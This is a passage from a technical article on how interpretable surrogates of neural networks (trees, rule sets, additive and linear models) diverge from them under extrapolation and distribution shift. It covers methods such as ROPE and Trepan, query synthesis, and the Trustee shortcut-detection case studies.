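Models can also diverge when every value is familiar. Suppose that the source network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the fitting data, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The additive surrogate

½·max(0, 2x₁ − 1) + ½·max(0, 2x₂ − 1)

matches it exactly on those data, because both formulas reduce to max(0, 2x − 1) when both features equal x. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the network outputs 0 and the surrogate outputs 0.5.

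A tree may do worse. If it splits only on x₁ and has a leaf for values above 0.9, it outputs 0.9 at the same point, because that is the leaf's average output in the fitting data. A tree that splits only on x₂ could be nearly right there but wrong at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The fitting data provide no basis for choosing between the two trees.

If the two features become independent, each still uniform between 0 and 1, the additive surrogate's R² falls from 1 to 0.625. Refitting it on the new data can raise R² to at most 0.8, which the model x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 − 1/6 achieves. The rise from 0.625 to 0.8 comes from information missing from the original data, and the remaining gap is due to the additive model's limited capacity.

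No additive model can close that gap, as the four corners of the square show. For any sum of single-feature curves, the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same total as the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the network, these totals are 1 and 0, so an additive surrogate must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one or more corners.

A pairwise term removes this restriction and lets the surrogate equal the network everywhere, but the surrogate still has to learn the right function. If the fitting data lie only on the diagonal, they determine the pairwise term only there, and elsewhere it depends on the smoothness penalty or other fitting details. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted their model's pairwise surfaces over the training points and found that some had steep slopes or bends where there were no data. A reader could easily mistake these for something the model had learned.

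Pairwise terms also can't express every interaction among three or more features. The network max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) equals 1 when all three features are 1 and 0 at the other seven corners of the unit cube. Any model with only single-feature and pairwise terms is off by at least 1/8 at one or more of the eight corners. Adding pairwise terms also doesn't change how step functions extrapolate, because a two-way lookup table reuses its last row or column for inputs past the range.

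Dimitriadis and colleagues tested how well their spline model, a smooth model with pairwise terms, fills gaps in real data. They used an evolutionary search to find compact regions inside each data set that a simple model predicted badly when trained on the remaining rows. They then trained the spline model and LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, on the rows outside those regions and tested both models inside them. The spline model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 data sets. The median advantage was about 0.12 and the mean was 0.25, but two data sets account for much of the mean.

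These scores measure accuracy against the true values, since neither model was imitating a network. They suggest that smooth curves often predict better than steps do in the gaps, at least for these tasks. The comparison left out 13 data sets on which neither model achieved an R² above 0 in the gaps. Whether smoothness also helps a surrogate depends on whether the network it imitates is smooth in the gaps.

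### Networks that level off

Some networks' outputs approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs instead of growing. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text data sets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as blurred photographs and sketches. As the difference grew, the outputs usually moved closer to the *optimal constant solution*, the one output that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, this is the average training label. For a standard classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

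Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how signals pass through the layers. The weights respond mainly to a few patterns common in training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, which are constants, dominate the output. These constants produced roughly the optimal constant solution. Exceptions included images designed to fool a digit classifier and photographs of faces with random specks added. The specks led a network to predict higher ages, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

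These results don't contradict the straight-line argument, which concerns inputs that keep growing in one direction. Blurring a photograph or redrawing it as a sketch leaves the pixel values within their usual limits. The claim that a ReLU network's output eventually moves arbitrarily far from a tree's therefore matters mainly for features such as income or debt, which can grow far beyond the data. For images and text, the gap is more likely to be limited, but it can still be large. For example, if a network returns to an average output of 10 while the tree's leaf outputs 19, they differ by 9. A rule list whose default is the average could come closer to the network, if none of its other rules applies to the unfamiliar input.

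Networks with *saturating activations*, such as tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, level off as the input moves farther along a ray. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range in either direction. The same reasoning applies to a network with many inputs, because along a single ray its output depends only on distance.

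When a network's output levels off outside the data, a linear surrogate's error usually grows without limit, while a tree's error stays bounded. Suppose the network computes 10·tanh(x/10) and the data run from 0 to 10. The network outputs about 7.6 at x = 10 and approaches 10 as x increases. A tree whose last leaf covers 9 to 10 outputs about 7.4, so its error above x = 10 never exceeds about 2.6. The tree's prediction is still too low because the data end before the network levels off.

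*Layer normalisation* has a similar effect. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten leaves the result unchanged. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that if an infinitely wide network trained to convergence has even one layer normalisation, its expected output stays within a finite bound for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In experiments with ordinary-sized ReLU networks and one input variable, the outputs of plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with layer normalisation quickly levelled off.

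However, the drift on images also occurs without normalisation. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation, and with neither.

Ziomek and colleagues also trained models on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. On small proteins, the R² against the true values was about 0.6 for every model. On large ones, it was 0.50 for networks with layer normalisation, 0.31 for a plain ReLU network and 0.27 for XGBoost, another ensemble of trees. The plain network and XGBoost can have similar scores but make different predictions, because the plain network was prone to extreme outputs, whereas an ensemble of trees can never output more than the sum of its trees' highest leaves.

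### When the surrogate extrapolates better than the network

When a surrogate diverges from the network it imitates, the surrogate is sometimes the better predictor. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a graph network on a simulation of dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. The network predicted each halo's overdensity, the excess of matter there relative to its surroundings. One part of the network computed a message from each nearby halo, and another turned the sum of the messages into a prediction. A search program then found a short formula for each part, and the researchers combined the two formulas into one equation.

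To test extrapolation, they removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the process on the rest. The resulting equation had the same form as before. These were the average absolute errors against the simulation:

| | Halos used for training | Denser halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos but considerably more accurate on the dense ones. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that simple formulas generalise well because mathematics describes the physical world so well. The researchers also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs, which may have helped and makes it less of a pure imitation than the other surrogates described here. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate, which was fitted only to its network's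 outputs, also predicted house values better than the network did in the highest tenth of incomes.

The formula is the better model for predicting overdensity on dense halos, with an average error of about 0.09 compared with the network's 0.14. But it is misleading there as a description of the network. The average errors differ by about 0.053, so the two models' predictions must differ by at least that much on average. Someone who used the formula to understand the network would underestimate the network's error on dense halos.

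## Rule and linear surrogates on shifted tabular data

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how much fidelity surrogates lose when they move from one real population to another. Their three datasets covered 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. The labels were whether a defendant committed a new crime while on bail, a student graduated on time, or a patient had a diabetes diagnosis. For each dataset, the researchers picked one place at random and fitted surrogates of a five-layer neural network to its records. They then compared the surrogates with the network on records from the other place.

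One surrogate came from *MUSE*, an algorithm that builds two-level rule sets, in which outer rules divide people into groups and inner rules predict the network's label within each group. MUSE's fidelity fell from 0.75 to 0.59 on the bail records, from 0.66 to 0.51 on the student records and from 0.79 to 0.61 on the health records. With two labels, always predicting the network's more common label gives a fidelity of at least 0.5, so the 0.51 on the student records is at most 0.01 better than that.

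*LIME* and *SHAP* explain one person's prediction at a time, using a linear model of how the network behaves on similar inputs. To describe the whole network, Lakkaraju and colleagues kept the linear models for a few representative people and applied the nearest one to everybody else. The LIME and SHAP sets lost 12 to 19% of their fidelity on shifted data, compared with 21 to 23% for MUSE. They think MUSE did worst because it relies entirely on the training data, while LIME and SHAP also query the network on altered inputs.

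The researchers measured the starting fidelity on the same rows they used to fit the surrogates. A surrogate usually matches the network better on those rows than on new rows from the same source, so the shift may not explain all of each drop in fidelity.

The researchers also generated artificial data to change one property at a time. They drew 5,000 inputs with between two and ten normally distributed features, gave them random labels, trained a network on them and fitted surrogates to the network. When they changed the correlations between features, MUSE lost the most fidelity, and LIME and SHAP lost almost as much. Changing the features' means or variances reduced fidelity much less for LIME and SHAP than for MUSE, which lost fidelity even when the means moved only slightly. Because the labels were random, these networks had no real pattern to learn, and their outputs may have been unusually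 hard to imitate.

### How ROPE fits a surrogate to the worst case

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed *ROPE* (Robust Post hoc Explanations) to reduce these losses. The analyst first chooses a set Δ of possible shifts. Each shift δ is a list of amounts to add to the features, such as 0.5 to income and 0 to everything else. ROPE then looks for the surrogate E whose worst result over these shifts is as good as possible:

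minimise over E: max over δ in Δ of the average over x of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

Here B is the source network, x comes from the fitting distribution, and the loss measures how much the two models disagree. The objective is called *minimax* because it minimises a maximum.

Finding the single worst shift for a whole population can be intractable, so ROPE gives each person their own worst shift and averages the results:

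minimise over E: the average over x of max over δ in Δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

This average is never smaller than the original maximum, so a low value of the new objective guarantees a value at least as low for the original. For example, say there are two people, Ann and Bob, and one shift causes a disagreement only about Ann and another only about Bob. Either shift alone gives an average disagreement of 1/2, but giving each person their own worst shift makes it 1. The new objective also has the standard form used in *adversarial training*, which fits a model to inputs deliberately altered to make it fail.

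Lakkaraju and colleagues want Δ to contain shifts that change a few features by limited amounts, because people often ask what a model would do if one or two facts about a person were different. A strict limit on the number of changed features makes the set hard to search, so they instead limit the size of each change to δ_max and the total size of all changes to s. If δ_max is at most 1, this set includes every shift that changes s or fewer features by up to δ_max each, along with some shifts that make smaller changes to many features.

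ROPE fits a linear or logistic surrogate one person at a time. For each person, it calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls with each feature. It then treats those slopes as constant, which turns the search for the worst shift into a *linear program*, a problem with a linear objective and linear limits. For example, suppose the slopes are 3, −2 and 0.5, no feature may move by more than 0.5, and the total movement may not exceed 1. The worst shift is then (0.5, −0.5, 0), which raises the loss by about 2.5. ROPE queries the network at the shifted input and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the disagreement there.

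The linear approximation can miss the true worst case. If the network returns only labels, its output has zero slope except where the label flips, so the linear program cannot detect a nearby flip.

Rule sets have no weights to adjust gradually, so ROPE draws a random sample of shifts and uses the worst of those. A rule counts as wrong about a person if the network gives any of that person's shifted copies a different label from the rule's. A search algorithm then looks for a short list of rules that covers many people with few such errors. To keep the search manageable, ROPE uses only the original input to check whether a rule applies. Suppose the rule is "if income is over 90,000, predict low risk" and an applicant earns 91,000. If a shift lowers the income to 85,000 and the network switches to high risk, the rule counts as wrong, although it no longer applies to that income. ROPE therefore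 tends to avoid rules near the network's decision boundaries.

ROPE's extra queries supply some of the missing information. In the earlier example with two identical features, changing only one feature moves the input off the diagonal, to points where the surrogate and the network can disagree. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that, for models with numerical outputs, if the average worst-case difference is at most ε, then changing one feature by up to δ_max changes the surrogate's output and the network's by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

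### Small drops and high fidelity

The researchers tested ROPE with a single logistic model, with a single rule set, and with several of each. For the versions with several models, they first divided people into clusters and then fitted one model per cluster. In each cell, the number on the left is fidelity on the fitting data and the number on the right is fidelity in the other place:

| Surrogate | Bail | Students | Health |
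|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

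ROPE's single logistic model lost only 3% of its fidelity on the bail records, but its fidelity was already low. It ended at 0.59, below LIME at 0.64 and SHAP at 0.66, so either of those would have better predicted the network's labels in the other state. Even a useless surrogate that calls every defendant low-risk would lose no fidelity if the network used that label equally often in both states.

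The results for the other versions of ROPE favor it more clearly. The version with a single rule set had lower fidelity than MUSE on all three datasets before the shift, but higher fidelity on all three afterward. The version with several rule sets had the highest fidelity on every dataset, before and after the shift. When the source models were gradient-boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 5%, while MUSE's fell by 14 to 25%.

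It is less clear how much of this comes from the worst-case objective. LIME and the version of ROPE with several logistic models used the same number of linear models, and both scored 0.79 on the bail records before the shift, but ROPE scored ten points higher after it. However, the experiment did not include ordinary logistic models fitted to the same clusters, so clustering could account for some of the difference.

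In another test, the researchers replaced the network with a logistic model trained on the bail records from one state and fitted surrogates to it using records from the other. This let them compare the surrogates' weights directly with the model's. The distance from the true weights was 2.69 for ROPE's single model, 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. ROPE came closest but didn't recover the source model, even though its surrogate family included that model.

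ROPE protects against the shifts in Δ, which someone has to choose. If a lender's past applicants earned up to 150,000 a year and δ_max corresponds to an income shift of 20,000, ROPE offers no protection for an applicant who earns 600,000. The objective also averages over the original population. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, they get only 1% of the weight, however badly the surrogate does on them, so ROPE offers little protection if that group later grows.

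### Groups with unusually low fidelity

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity can vary within one population. They fitted additive models and small decision trees to networks trained on four tabular data sets, and compared fidelity across groups defined by sex or race. None of the models received sex or race as an input. On records of law students, fidelity for the lowest group was 13.5 percentage points below the average with the additive surrogate and 11.5 points below it with the tree. On the other three data sets, the gaps were between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

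These figures come from held-out data with no shift. If a new intake came entirely from the worst-matched group of law students, and the mix within that group stayed the same, the additive surrogate's fidelity would fall by 13.5 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues then repeated rows from the smaller groups until every group had equal weight, and refitted the trees. This did little to close the gaps on most data sets. Repeated rows contain no new information, and a small tree that uses a split on one group has fewer left for the others. The group with the lowest fidelity also wasn't always the smallest, so giving small groups extra weight can favor the wrong group.

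An analyst who already has data from the new population can use it when growing the surrogate tree. *ShapShift* (2026) uses surrogate trees to explain why a network's average output changes between two populations. If the network's average within each leaf stays the same, the change must come from different proportions of people reaching each leaf. If the averages within leaves change too, the tree leaves part of the change unexplained. For example, a leaf for incomes above 90,000 can't show that the new applicants in it are much richer than the old ones. On home-loan and diabetes data, trees grown using both populations left less of the change unexplained than trees grown in the usual way.

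### High and low extremes

Eshbaugh's tests concern linear surrogates and values outside the fitted range. Eshbaugh's *linearity score* is the R² between a network and the linear model that best imitates it. The score was −0.01 for a network trained to compute x·sin(x) between −4 and 4. That function is symmetric around zero, so the best line is flat and captures none of its variation.

The table sets the scores from the Californian housing test, in which both models learned only from the middle 80% of incomes, beside each model's root-mean-square error against actual house values:

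| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The low R² among the poorest districts may partly reflect low variance in the network's output there, because R² divides the models' squared differences by that variance. If the output had half as much variance there as in the middle, the score would fall from 0.65 to 0.3 even if the typical difference between the models stayed the same. This is plausible because incomes can't fall below zero, so the lowest tenth covers a narrow range.

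The highest tenth probably covers a much wider range of incomes. If both models' outputs rise with income, a wide range gives the network's output a large variance, and the score can stay high even as the gap between the models grows. The network also uses ReLU units, so its output tends to become linear soon after the training data end, and a linear surrogate can follow it well there if the slopes are similar. Eshbaugh's explanation, that the network is highly nonlinear at low incomes, may also be right. The mean squared differences in each range, not divided by the variance, would help to separate these explanations.

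The data set caps house values at about 500,000 dollars, which may help explain why the surrogate's error is smaller in the highest tenth. A network whose output keeps rising with income would overshoot in rich districts, and a line with a gentler slope would overshoot less.

Rule sets can diverge from their networks in a similar way. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained networks on three medical data sets and used a genetic algorithm to find rule sets that matched the networks' labels. The algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines candidate rule sets and keeps the best. They trained the networks on people whose measurements all lay in the middle of the range, then tested both the networks and the rule sets on people with extreme values. They report accuracy against the true diagnoses instead of fidelity, but some of their results limit what the fidelity could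 have been.

On the breast cancer data, with the middle 80% used for training, the network made no errors on held-out cases from the middle, so the rule sets' 94.7% accuracy there was also their fidelity to the network. On the extreme cases, the rule sets were more accurate than the network (90.9% against 75.9%), so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of cases, which puts fidelity at 85% at most. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded short rule sets, the average number of conditions fell from about 39 to 1.5. Fidelity in the middle was again 94.7%, and on the extreme cases it was at most 83.4%.

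The diabetes results barely narrow the range of possible fidelity. On extreme cases, the two models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, which could happen if they agreed almost perfectly or if they disagreed often but were wrong about equally often.

### Using a surrogate to find the network's faults

Surrogates fitted on ordinary data have nevertheless helped people discover that a model will fail on other data. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced *Trustee*, a program that extracts decision trees from models that classify internet traffic. Engineers read the trees to look for shortcuts, patterns that give the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason.

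Trustee fits a tree to a random sample of the data, finds the rows on which the tree and the source model disagree, and adds those rows to the pool again so that later samples include them more often. After a set number of rounds, typically 50, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most inputs. It repeats this process, typically ten times, and returns the tree that agrees most with the others. This guards against choosing a tree that reflects an unlucky sample. But every row comes from the original data, so the trees can all agree on that data and still mispredict the model's output on other inputs.

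In one case, the source network had learned to use the first 784 bytes of each session to tell whether traffic came through a VPN, a service that encrypts a user's connection. Trustee's tree checked only three bytes and matched all of the network's labels on the test data. The engineers found that most VPN recordings lacked a header present in all the others. The same byte position therefore held a protocol number in most VPN sessions and part of a machine's hardware address in the rest, and neither shows whether a session uses a VPN.

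Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the network should have misclassified all of them, but its F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of classification error, stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.856 when the researchers altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had helped them find a real fault, the network's reliance on the headers, but it was wrong about which bytes mattered. Many header bytes separated the two kinds of traffic equally well, and the tree needed only three of them.

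Another case involved *Heartbleed*, an attack that tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. The source model was a random forest, and the surrogate tree identified Heartbleed by the large size of the server's replies. After removing that feature, the researchers found that the timing of the replies separated the attacks almost as well, because the attackers in the training data had never closed their connections. They then generated 1,000 new attacks with similar reply sizes but closed each connection promptly. The forest missed all of them. The tree's original rule should have caught them, so the surrogate and the forest disagreed on the inputs that exposed the forest's fault.

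A third tree more accurately indicated where a classifier would fail. It showed that the classifier identified port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for openings, by the absence of a second packet. Most port scans on a university network included a second packet, and the classifier missed most of the scans there.

A surrogate can reveal a fault in this way only if the fault already affects the network's outputs on the fitting data. The VPN network used the headers on ordinary sessions, so a tree fitted to those sessions could include them. The earlier network levels off at x = 12, which a surrogate fitted between 0 and 10 cannot show. The fault must also affect enough rows to appear in a small tree, and the reader must know the subject well enough to find the rule suspicious. Even then, another feature may explain the same outputs, so the reader should change the suspected feature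 and query the network before concluding that the network uses it.

A surrogate may also rely on a shortcut more heavily than the network it imitates. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) planted a shortcut in the data and compared a large traffic classifier with small ones, some of them trained to imitate it. When the shortcut was not perfectly reliable, the small classifiers relied on it about twice as much as the large one, whether or not they were trained to imitate it. A small tree might have the same tendency, though these classifiers weren't interpretable surrogates.

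Trustee's trees can still help researchers decide what data to collect. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used them over three rounds of training. In the first round, trees from four different models had identical top branches, which suggests that the shortcut came from the data the models shared. The shortcut was a packet field called TTL, which had the same value on almost all the machines that produced the harmless traffic. The researchers collected new data without that pattern, found another shortcut in the second set of trees, and changed the collection again. The third set showed no obvious shortcut, though the paper notes that closer inspection and more rounds might still improve the data.

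## Constructing new inputs to query the network

When an algorithm fits a decision tree to a fixed set of rows, every split divides the rows, so decisions lower in the tree are based on fewer rows. With 1,000 rows and balanced splits, each of the 128 leaves at depth 7 gets about 8 rows. Suppose the network gives label A to 60% of the inputs that could reach one of these leaves. In a random sample of 8 such inputs, A is in the minority 17% of the time and tied 23%, so the leaf can easily get the wrong label.

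Having few rows also makes it hard to choose good tests. One level higher, each node has about 16 rows, and the algorithm picks the feature that best separates their labels. If 30 yes-or-no features are unrelated to the network's output, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them matches the labels, directly or in reverse, on 12 or more of the 16 rows. With 1,000 rows, a 75% match would almost never happen by chance.

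Vidal and Ferry mention decision diagrams as a remedy for having too few rows at deep nodes, since branches can rejoin and pool their rows. A surrogate's builder can add rows more directly, because the network can label any input. In *query synthesis*, an algorithm constructs new inputs and queries the network on them, so a node at depth 7 can have as many rows as the root node.

### How Trepan grows a tree

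Craven and Shavlik's program Trepan always uses at least a set number of inputs to choose each test. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the program most fully.

Trepan first records the network's label for every training row and estimates how each feature is distributed. It counts frequencies for categorical features, and for numeric ones it places a small bell curve on each observed value and sums the curves. To construct an input, it draws each feature's value separately, using only values that satisfy the tests on the path to the current node. If the path requires an income above 40,000 and a prior default, Trepan draws the income from the part of the curve above 40,000, sets prior default to yes and draws the other features without restriction. The network then labels the input. If 8 training rows reach a node and the minimum is 1,000,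 Trepan adds 992 synthetic inputs before it chooses a test.

Drawing each feature's value separately ignores the correlations between features. Trepan partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes from the training rows that reach them. It uses the new estimates if a statistical test shows that they differ from those at higher nodes. For example, if high earners pay high rents, Trepan can then draw high rents on the high-income side of a split.

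Each test can take the form *m-of-n*, which requires at least m of n conditions to hold. For example, a test could require at least two of prior default, no savings, and income below 20,000. An ordinary tree would need five tests to express this. Trepan starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as they help separate the labels.

Many tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next, but Trepan always expands the leaf with the highest value of

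reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. This is a *best-first* search. A leaf that receives half of all inputs and has a fidelity of 98% scores 0.01. A leaf that receives 1% of inputs and has a fidelity of 50% scores only 0.005, so Trepan expands it later. If the tree reaches its size limit first, the rare group is left with a rule that is no better than a coin toss. Synthetic inputs solve the shortage of rows for such a group, but the score still favours common inputs.

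Trepan stops splitting a node once its formula gives high confidence that nearly all inputs reaching the node have the same label. 52 inputs with identical labels are enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching the node share that label.

### Trepan's results

Craven tested Trepan on six classification tasks, with at least 10,000 inputs per decision and at most 31 tests per tree. The source was a single network in five tasks and a group of 20 networks in the telephone task. Craven also ran one version without synthetic inputs and another that drew them uniformly from the whole input space:

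| Task | Fidelity | Without synthetic inputs | With uniform synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 96.0% | Worse | Much worse |
| Stress in English words | 91.0% | Worse | Much worse |
| Promoters in DNA | 89.1% | Worse | No large loss |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | About the same | No large loss |
| Votes in Congress | 96.8% | About the same | No large loss |
| Telephone faults | 89.3% | Better (over 95%) | Much worse |

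Fidelity was 0.9 to 3.4 points higher than a year earlier on the four tasks that Craven and Shavlik had used then. The earlier version of the program considered at least 1,000 inputs per decision and allowed 15 tests, but other details also changed between the versions.

Synthetic inputs made little difference for protein-coding DNA, probably because the training sets were already very large. They lowered fidelity in the telephone task, where many features depend on one another. Craven attributes the drop to drawing each feature's value separately, which produced misleading combinations. The tree then used some of its limited number of tests on inputs that never occur.

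All these figures come from held-out rows of the original data, so they favour trees that concentrate on common inputs. Craven notes that uniform sampling is reasonable if the goal is equally high fidelity across the input space. A tree fitted to uniform samples might do better after the inputs shift, even though it does worse on the held-out rows, but the experiments did not measure this.

One other experiment did vary the inputs. Craven extracted a tree with four tests from a network that controlled simulated elevators, and found that its fidelity was between 89% and 92% under three patterns of passenger traffic. The tree and the network mostly disagreed in states where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so small changes in those ratings could also have reversed the network's choice.

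### Sampling from a mixture of clusters

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) replaced Trepan's separate model of each feature with a *mixture of Gaussians*, which describes the training inputs as overlapping clusters, each with its own bell curve for every feature. The features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters together can capture correlations between them. For example, one cluster might hold young applicants with low incomes and low rents, and another older applicants with high incomes and high rents.

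The trees use ordinary single-feature tests, so the path to a node sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To sample an input within those limits, the algorithm first calculates what fraction of each cluster lies inside them. Suppose two clusters are equally common and the path requires an income above 90,000, which holds for 2% of the first cluster and 50% of the second. The algorithm then picks the second cluster with probability 0.50/0.52, or 96%. It draws each feature from that cluster's bell curves, cut off at the limits, and queries the network for a label. After n samples, it chooses the split that best separates the labels and repeats the process at the two new nodes.

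Bastani and colleagues prove that as n grows, the resulting tree converges to the *exact greedy tree*, which the same procedure would build if it could calculate every split's benefit exactly under the sampling distribution. For any positive ε and δ, a large enough n ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that the two trees disagree on at most a share ε of inputs from that distribution. The theorem requires the exact greedy tree to be well defined, which presumably rules out ties between equally good splits. The sampling density must also be bounded, continuous, and zero outside some finite region. A Gaussian mixture's density is positive everywhere, so strictly the theorem applies only if the mixture is tapered to zero far from the data.

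The guarantee removes the error from having too few rows, but even the exact greedy tree may imitate the network poorly if it is too small or its early splits are badly chosen. The sampling distribution is also only an estimate, based on the old data, of where the inputs will lie.

In tests on five problems, with 31 nodes per tree, the extracted trees matched their source models better than trees that CART fitted to the training rows alone. For a random forest that classified wines, the extracted tree had an F1 score of 0.938 against the forest's labels, compared with 0.890 for the CART tree. For a neural network on the same data, the scores were closer, at 0.913 and 0.905, and the data set has only 178 wines. On a control task, the extracted tree matched the source policy's actions 86.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the CART tree. As with Trepan, the classification scores come from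 held-out rows of the original data.

### A combination that the data lack

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants. Half are under 30, and none of these has more than one mortgage. Of the 500 older applicants, 100 have two or more. The network predicts high risk only for people under 30 with two or more mortgages, so it labels every past applicant "low risk". A tree fitted to these rows has a single leaf and a held-out fidelity of 100%.

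If Trepan needed at least 10,000 inputs at the first node, it would add 9,000 synthetic applicants there. About half would be under 30, and a tenth would have two or more mortgages. Because Trepan draws age and mortgages separately, about 5% of the synthetic applicants, or 450, would be in both groups, and the network labels all 450 high risk. A tree with one m-of-n test, "both of: under 30, two or more mortgages", then matches the network on every input. If the lender moves to a region where 10% of applicants have this combination, the single-leaf tree's fidelity falls to 90%, while the new tree's stays at 100%.

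Trepan finds the missing group here because its model of the data is wrong. A model that had learned that young applicants never have two mortgages would not have drawn any who do. The more closely a sampler reproduces the original data, the less it can reveal about combinations missing from that data. But drawing features separately also caused the trouble in the telephone task, and it can produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment.

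Trepan and the mixture method both draw values from curves fitted to past incomes, so if those incomes end at 150,000, neither method is likely to query an income of 600,000. They can help in regions with little data and sometimes with new combinations of values, but hardly at all with values far beyond the observed range.

### Other ways to choose queries

*Uniform sampling over a box* can reach that income if the box is wide enough, but it wastes more queries as the number of features grows. If the data fill the middle half of each of 20 features' ranges, only about one uniform input in a million falls where the data lie, so the tree learns mostly from inputs unlike any in the data.

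Some methods search for new inputs but limit how far those inputs can be from the original data. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes an attack that copies a model through its public interface. The attack combines feature values from two existing inputs or changes some values in one. It discards results too far from the original data, keeps the candidate farthest from the inputs it already has, and repeats. Combining a 22-year-old who has no mortgage with a 50-year-old who has two could produce the applicant missing from the lender's data. The distance limit makes strange inputs less likely, but it also excludes an income of 600,000.

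*Boundary search* concentrates queries where the network's label changes. If an applicant with an income of 40,000 gets one label and an otherwise identical one with 90,000 gets the other, a query at 65,000 shows which half of the interval contains a change. Ten such queries locate a threshold to within about 50. This is a very efficient way to place a tree's tests, but it requires two inputs with different labels to start from. The lender's data can't supply them because all 1,000 labels are the same.

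Inputs near a boundary can also be too similar to one another. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares attacks that copy tree models using counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that receive a different label. For the same number of queries, counterfactuals from DiCE, which is designed to produce varied ones, often gave better copies than those from OCEAN, which looks for the closest. In a related approach, *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) fits a tree to an optimisation problem and samples more around any points it finds with the label of interest.

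An analyst can also query *inputs on which candidate surrogates disagree*. The single-leaf tree and the tree with the m-of-n test give the same label to all 1,000 past applicants and differ only on young people with two or more mortgages. Querying the network about one such person eliminates one of the two trees. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) applies this approach to every tree of a given depth by encoding the trees in one logical formula and using approximate counts of its solutions to guide the queries.

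With 10 yes-or-no features, there are 16,000 ways to fill in a tree with three tests and four labelled leaves (10³ × 2⁴). If each query eliminated half of the remaining trees, 14 queries would be enough to find the right one, assuming that one of them matches the network on every input. If none does, enough queries will rule out all 16,000, and the analyst must choose a tree by some other standard, such as average fidelity over a stated distribution.

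Another option is to train a second model to propose difficult inputs. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) does this for surrogates of physics simulations. A generator learns which simulation settings tend to give the surrogate large errors, and produces more of them as training continues. Trepan's best-first score has a similar purpose, but it selects whole leaves and also weights them by how common their inputs are. A generator trained only to find large errors could use many queries on inputs that never occur in practice, especially if the surrogate is too simple to fit them.

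### What queries can achieve in principle

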